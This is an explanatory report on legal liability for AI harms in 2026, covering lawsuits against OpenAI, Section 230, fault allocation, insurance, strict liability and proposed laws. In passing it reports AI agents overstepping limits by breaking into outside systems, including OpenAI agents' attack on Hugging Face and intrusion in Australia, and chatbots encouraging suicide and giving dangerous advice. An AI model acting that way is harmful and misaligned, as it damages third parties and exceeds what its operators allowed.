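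A federal judge has allowed a case about a man who killed his mother and himself to continue. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of similar cases in state court (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He refused because the state cases would not resolve all the claims in the federal one, a reason unrelated to whether OpenAI was at fault.

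#### The states' cases

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint also seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents.

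Texas sued OpenAI on October 23 under state consumer protection laws. It wants a court to make OpenAI block minors from its product and get approval for each new model from a court-appointed evaluator (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). That would give an outsider the power to stop a release, which no American regulator has under the voluntary testing arrangements. Klibanoff also notes that Ken Paxton, the attorney general who sued, was running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Paxton's candidacy and Musk's support are reasons to read the press release sceptically, but the allegations may still be true.

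The states are suing over deception, which avoids some of the problems the families face. They can focus on whether OpenAI's statements about safety misled people, and may not have to prove that the company should have foreseen a particular death. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that the statements were accurate or too vague to mislead anyone.

#### Is a chatbot a product?

The judge in *Garcia* treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A family could therefore argue that the app should have checked users' ages, but would find it harder to argue that a particular sentence was defective. Many cases involve both design and expression. For example, a chatbot's flattering tone is conveyed in words but results from its developer's choices.

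Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the ruling established that the company's language model is a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* calls the ruling another sign of a possible shift. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it left the question open. The cautious interpretation is better because one trial judge was deciding only whether the claims could continue, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

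The judge also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law takes this to mean that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect such output, but the judge did not rule that.

In the coordinated cases in San Francisco, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families call its design choices product defects. This was still a central dispute as of December 1.

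#### Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts a lie about a neighbour. The protection does not apply if the company is even partly responsible for the "creation or development" of the content. A chatbot writes its own answers, so AI companies have a weaker claim to the protection than social networks do. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, has said it will not be a defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content.

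Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss *Garcia*, so the case does not support Stan's claim that courts have already rejected this defence for chatbots. A 2026 federal ruling in California, *Bouck v. Meta*, is more directly relevant but concerns scam advertisements. The court accepted that text or images chosen entirely by Meta's AI tool could be Meta's own creation. Lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call that conclusion unprecedented and note that the court could have denied Meta protection on other grounds.

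*Bouck* was also an early ruling, and the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. As Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, it does not bind other courts, and an appeal court may never confirm it. Its reasoning would probably apply even more strongly to a chatbot that writes a whole answer. A company might have a stronger case when its model accurately quotes a website, since someone else wrote those words.

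## Dividing the cost among developers, deployers, users and insurers

When an AI product injures someone, a court may find several parties at fault, and one of them may have no money. How law, contracts and insurers divide the cost affects how much the victim receives and who has a reason to prevent further injuries.

### The cheapest precaution

Economists who study accidents often recommend charging whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In the warfarin case, suppose the app builder could have spent $20,000 on programming the app to send each patient's list of medicines to the model, and the developer could have spent $200,000 on training the model to ask about other medicines before recommending a drug. If this is the only app with the problem, the builder should pay.

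If 50 health apps have the same gap, their builders would need to spend $1 million in total to fix it, while the developer could still fix it for $200,000. But the developer may not know about the gap, especially if the builders have zero data retention contracts. Each builder can discover the gap in its own app but has no way of knowing that the other 49 share it.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes dividing responsibility by whose decisions shaped the harmful output. The developer chose the model's goal and training, the deployer chose the audience, instructions and safeguards, and the user wrote the request. The more specifically a party's choices pointed towards the harm, the larger its share. Hilbert compares the developer to the maker of a die, who sets the odds but doesn't choose the throw. Someone also has to keep watching for harm after release.

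For a single app, Hilbert's test gives the same answer as the cheapest-precaution test, because the builder decided what to send the model. With 50 apps, it would still point mainly to the builders, although the developer could prevent the injuries for a fifth of the cost. Courts often consider both kinds of argument when they divide fault. California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy but still lets them present evidence of other parties' fault (DLA Piper, 2025).

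### Ten million dollars and a bankrupt deployer

Suppose an AI product causes $10 million of damage to a bystander. A court assigns 60% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the developer and 10% to the user. The deployer is bankrupt and uninsured.

Under several liability, each party at fault owes the victim only its own share of the damages. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any party at fault, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares. Some American states use rules between these two.

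| Rule | Developer pays | User pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Joint liability | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| The solvent parties split the bankrupt party's share | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Joint liability for economic losses only, if these are $6 million | $6.6 million | $1 million | $7.6 million |

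California generally uses the last rule in negligence cases. Economic losses include medical bills and lost wages. Liability for pain and suffering remains separate. The table assumes the user can pay. If the user has no money either, the victim recovers $3 million under separate liability, while the developer pays all $10 million under joint liability.

When a liable party can't pay its share of the damages, joint liability makes another company that was partly at fault cover it, while separate liability leaves the loss with the victim, who was not at fault. The developer could also have checked the deployer's finances or required it to carry insurance, which the victim had no chance to do.

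Under joint liability, however, a rich company that was only 5% to blame could have to pay almost all the damages. A developer facing that risk might stop selling to small firms. Some states therefore apply joint liability only to parties above a certain share of the fault, such as 50%. The developer in this example would fall below that threshold, so the victim would again get $4 million. Hilbert would keep joint liability for harm that several parties caused together and that can't be cleanly divided among them. When several companies are liable for a defective product, the EU's revised product directive makes them jointly liable to the injured person.

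If the user is also the victim, most American states would reduce the award by the user's 10% share, to $9 million. Under separate liability, the victim would recover only the developer's $3 million. In a few states, any fault by the victim can defeat a negligence claim.

### What the contracts already say

Developers and deployers usually agree on how to divide much of the cost before any harm occurs. The table summarises the standard business terms of three large providers in 2025. Large customers often negotiate their own terms.

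| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the provider covers for its customer | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers for the provider | Over its inputs, or use that breaks the rules | Over its inputs, its application, or use that breaks the rules | Over its data, its application, or use that breaks the rules |
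| General cap on liability | 12 months of fees | 12 months of fees | 12 months of fees |
| Rule on medical advice | A qualified professional must review it first | No tailored advice without a licensed professional's involvement | No clinical use, and no replacing professional advice |

The providers' indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal claims, apply if the customer's chatbot reproduces a copyrighted photograph but not if it gives a patient dangerous advice. The clinic's app, which answered the woman on warfarin without involving a professional, would have broken all three providers' rules. Its builder might therefore have to pay the developer's legal costs as well as its own.

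The cap matters most when the deployer is solvent. Suppose the deployer pays the victim the full $10 million, recovers $1 million from the user, and asks the developer for its $3 million share. If the deployer had spent $200,000 on the model in the previous year, the cap could limit what it recovers from the developer to that amount. The deployer would then bear $8.8 million, although the court assigned it only 60% of the fault.

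Contracts between developers and deployers do not bind the victim, who never signed them and can still sue the developer. If the developer has to pay, it can claim the money back under the deployer's indemnity, but a bankrupt deployer cannot pay. A developer that wants protection therefore has to check that its riskier customers are insured. A deployer should compare the cap on the developer's liability with the damage its product could do and try to negotiate a higher one, particularly if a fault in the model could injure many people at once.

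### What a developer must tell a deployer

A deployer can take sensible precautions only if it knows the model's weaknesses. Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. It must include at least:

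- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can be built into
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
- the release date and the relevant software versions
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training data, where relevant

Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the code of practice also agree to answer a deployer's requests for further information needed for integration, normally within 14 days.

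If a developer's tests showed that its model rarely asks about other medicines, the developer should probably disclose that as a limitation. But the minimum list of disclosures does not mention failures in other customers' products, so an app builder might never learn that the same problem had already occurred in dozens of other apps. The rule also does not require a builder that discovers the problem to tell the developer, although its contract could. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

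### Fine-tuning, tools and open weights

A firm that fine-tunes a model may introduce a fault, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can do so without knowing how the developer built the original. Investigators can compare the two versions by asking both the same question, but only if someone has kept a working copy of the original. For example, if the original asks about other medicines and the fine-tuned version does not, the firm probably removed the precaution. If both give a dangerous answer, the developer should share the blame.

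Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as the developer of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few deployers use that much, so most will not take on a model developer's duties under the AI Act, though they can still be liable for the products they build.

Giving a model tools shifts responsibility towards the deployer. A clerk may catch a mistake in a letter that a model has only drafted, but a model connected to the payment system can send the money itself. The deployer chose to connect it and could have required a person to approve large payments. Yao would also give developers duties under a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require an agent to check the limits of its task, show how certain it is, confirm important steps with the user and keep a log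 that investigators can use.

Open weights make the cost much harder to divide. Hilbert argues that if an open-weight developer gives adequate warnings, more of the responsibility can move to the people who deploy and use the model. This argument is fair when a clinic downloads a model and ignores its documented limits, but less convincing when someone downloads a model to strip out its safeguards. A warning will not stop that person, and the developer knows that people do this routinely. The victim may also be unable to identify the person responsible, which leaves the developer as the only defendant who can pay. Whether the court applies joint or separate liability could then largely decide the case.

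Liability is also harder to divide when the developer and deployer are in different countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a hypothetical Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Someone harmed by the chatbot could probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would owe anything.

### Why insurers struggle

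Insurers set prices from past claims, but generative AI has a short history and the products keep changing. A year of claims against one model is weak evidence about its successor, which may even have the same name. Suppose an insurer estimates that a clinic has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, which implies a premium of $10,000 before expenses. If the true chance could be ten times higher or lower, the right premium could be anything from $1,000 to $100,000.

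Losses that occur together are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 such clinics and the 1% estimate is correct. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 a year, costing $100 million. The total will rarely exceed $130 million, so a modest reserve is enough.

Now suppose that all 10,000 clinics use the same model and that claims come only from a fault in that model. The fault has a 1% chance of appearing in any year and would affect every clinic. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. That is a century of premiums, and the amount owed grows with each clinic the insurer adds.

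An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI failure that produced 10,000 losses at once. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping what it pays for any single event or by spreading its customers across several models. Spreading customers requires the insurer to know which model each one uses, and the customer may not know the exact version.

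Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone must respond. Private insurers do best when victims are easy to identify and damage is easy to measure, as with a company's losses from a chatbot's false statement. For rarer disasters, such as nuclear accidents, governments often have to cover losses above a ceiling. A model fault that disrupts hospitals in several countries at once would probably need similar support.

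### Exclusions and new policies

Many older policies mention AI nowhere, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about whether they cover it. Insurers have started to remove the doubt by excluding it:

- Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a business's general liability policy.
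- W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It removes claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.
- AIG and Great American, along with Berkley, asked US regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. AIG said it had no plans to use its own at the time.

A clinic whose general policy has the Verisk exclusion might still be covered for the warfarin case under its malpractice policy. It should check both policies before introducing the app, since the exclusions are optional and differ between insurers.

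Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian startup, launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims and other losses if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, audits AI agents against its own standard and offers up to $50 million of cover. Tran reports that major insurers are also piloting policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements.

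A policy that covers only declining performance would not pay out if the clinic's model had always given the wrong answer about warfarin, because the model would not have got worse. A buyer should also compare the policy's limit with the number of people the product reaches. Cover of $50 million would pay for five losses like the $10 million example, but only $5,000 each for 10,000 injured people.

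### Strict liability

Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its model causes even if nobody can prove the developer was careless. Its main advantage is that it gives developers a financial reason to take precautions that outsiders cannot see. Suppose a training change costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of expected harm, but a court would notice its absence in only one case out of five. Skipping the change would cost the developer an average of $0.6 million in damages under negligence, which is less than the price of the change, but $3 million under strict liability.

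Opponents object that the developer would also pay for harm that others could prevent more cheaply. If the developer always paid for the warfarin injuries, the app builder would have little reason to spend $20,000 on the fix. Courts can reduce this problem by still making the builder pay for its share of the fault. The rule's effect is also limited by the developer's assets, because a company that owes several times its value loses no more than one that owes exactly its value.

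The case for strict liability is strongest when a developer runs its own agent and the agent breaks into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's did in Australia. No deployer or user was involved, and the victim could hardly have known what the developer was testing. The case is weaker for a general-purpose model inside another company's app.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a set standard. It gives small developers a clear target and every developer a reason to submit to outside checks. Suppose meeting the standard reduces a model's expected harm from $10 million to $4 million a year. With full immunity, though, the victims would bear the remaining $4 million, and the developer would have no financial reason to spend $1 million on an improvement that would prevent another $3 million of harm.

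California considered this trade-off in SB 813. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version would have let a developer use certification by an approved private body as a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. The legislature removed that protection. Under the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

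The audits are voluntary. The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, but the state has until 2028 to decide how auditors qualify. Auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result. A companion law requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

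The final version of SB 813 is better because a careful company can show the jury its audit, and the victim can show what the auditor missed. But it offers companies less certainty, so fewer may volunteer to be audited.

### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that the people they injure get paid. If a similar rule had required the bankrupt deployer in the $10 million example to carry a $5 million policy, the victim would recover $9 million under separate liability instead of $4 million. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect products and charge careless companies more. Tran adds that insurers could compensate victims without first resolving which company in a long chain was at fault.

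Insurers may not want to sell mandatory AI liability cover. If they are excluding AI because they cannot price the risk, a law that requires cover could force small companies out of the market while large ones set aside their own money for claims. A $5 million minimum for cover would also offer little protection in a year when one fault hits 10,000 policyholders. It would make sense to apply the requirement first to deployers in fields such as medicine, where insurers already know what injuries cost, and to have the government cover losses above a ceiling.

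### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from a whole industry and pays victims without requiring them to prove fault. Hilbert's two American examples are a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose, and shared accident insurance to which nuclear operators must contribute. Roughly 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

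A fund could pay people like the woman on warfarin within months, even if nobody kept the records she would need in court. A levy of about a quarter of a cent per request could raise $100 million a year for the fund from a service that handles 100 million requests a day.

Deciding whom a compensation fund should pay would be much harder for generative models than for vaccines. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates as 630,000 people. Many of them would presumably have been ill anyway, and the fund would have to decide which ones ChatGPT had harmed. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same rate, and it would be hard to collect on models that people run on their own computers.

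Tran questions whether taxpayers should support such a fund. Governments help compensate vaccine injuries partly because vaccination protects everyone, and it is less clear that a commercial chatbot benefits everyone. The nuclear model is a better fit for rare disasters that no single company could pay for, while courts and insurers would handle ordinary injuries. Hilbert likewise sees pooled funds as a complement to fault-based liability.

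### The Senate bill of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems. He argued that "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, are sponsoring the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking.

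*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Leading developers test their models for this ability, so most disputes would be about whether their precautions were reasonable.

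This is a form of negligence, but Hawley's slogan suggests a stricter standard. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the hearing to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also warned that hacking laws, which lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind, often require proof of intent. Other Republicans on the panel worried more about falling behind China, and President Trump has urged restraint in regulation.

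It is unclear whether the senators formally introduced the bill that week. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said they had "announced" it. No vote had been reported by early December.

An earlier bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, has a wider scope but has not become law either. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims against developers and deployers. It would override state law only where the two conflict, as the law firm Leake Andersson explains in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

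### The EU's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who have to prove fault, but later withdrew it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main tools: courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, in some cases, would have presumed that the provider's fault caused the harm. The revised Product Liability Directive has similar tools, but it does not cover a company's own losses and may not help someone harmed by an agent that its developer is still testing.

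The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). A European Parliament committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that it would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her criticism is reasonable because each country writes a directive into its own law, but national fault rules already differ without this one. The withdrawal became official on October 6, 2025.

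A year later, the incidents with AI agents revived the debate. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that some members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to bring the directive back, and that the Commission defended withdrawing it. By October 26, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over the question, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The directive remains withdrawn, so a claimant in Europe who has to prove fault still depends on the applicable national law.
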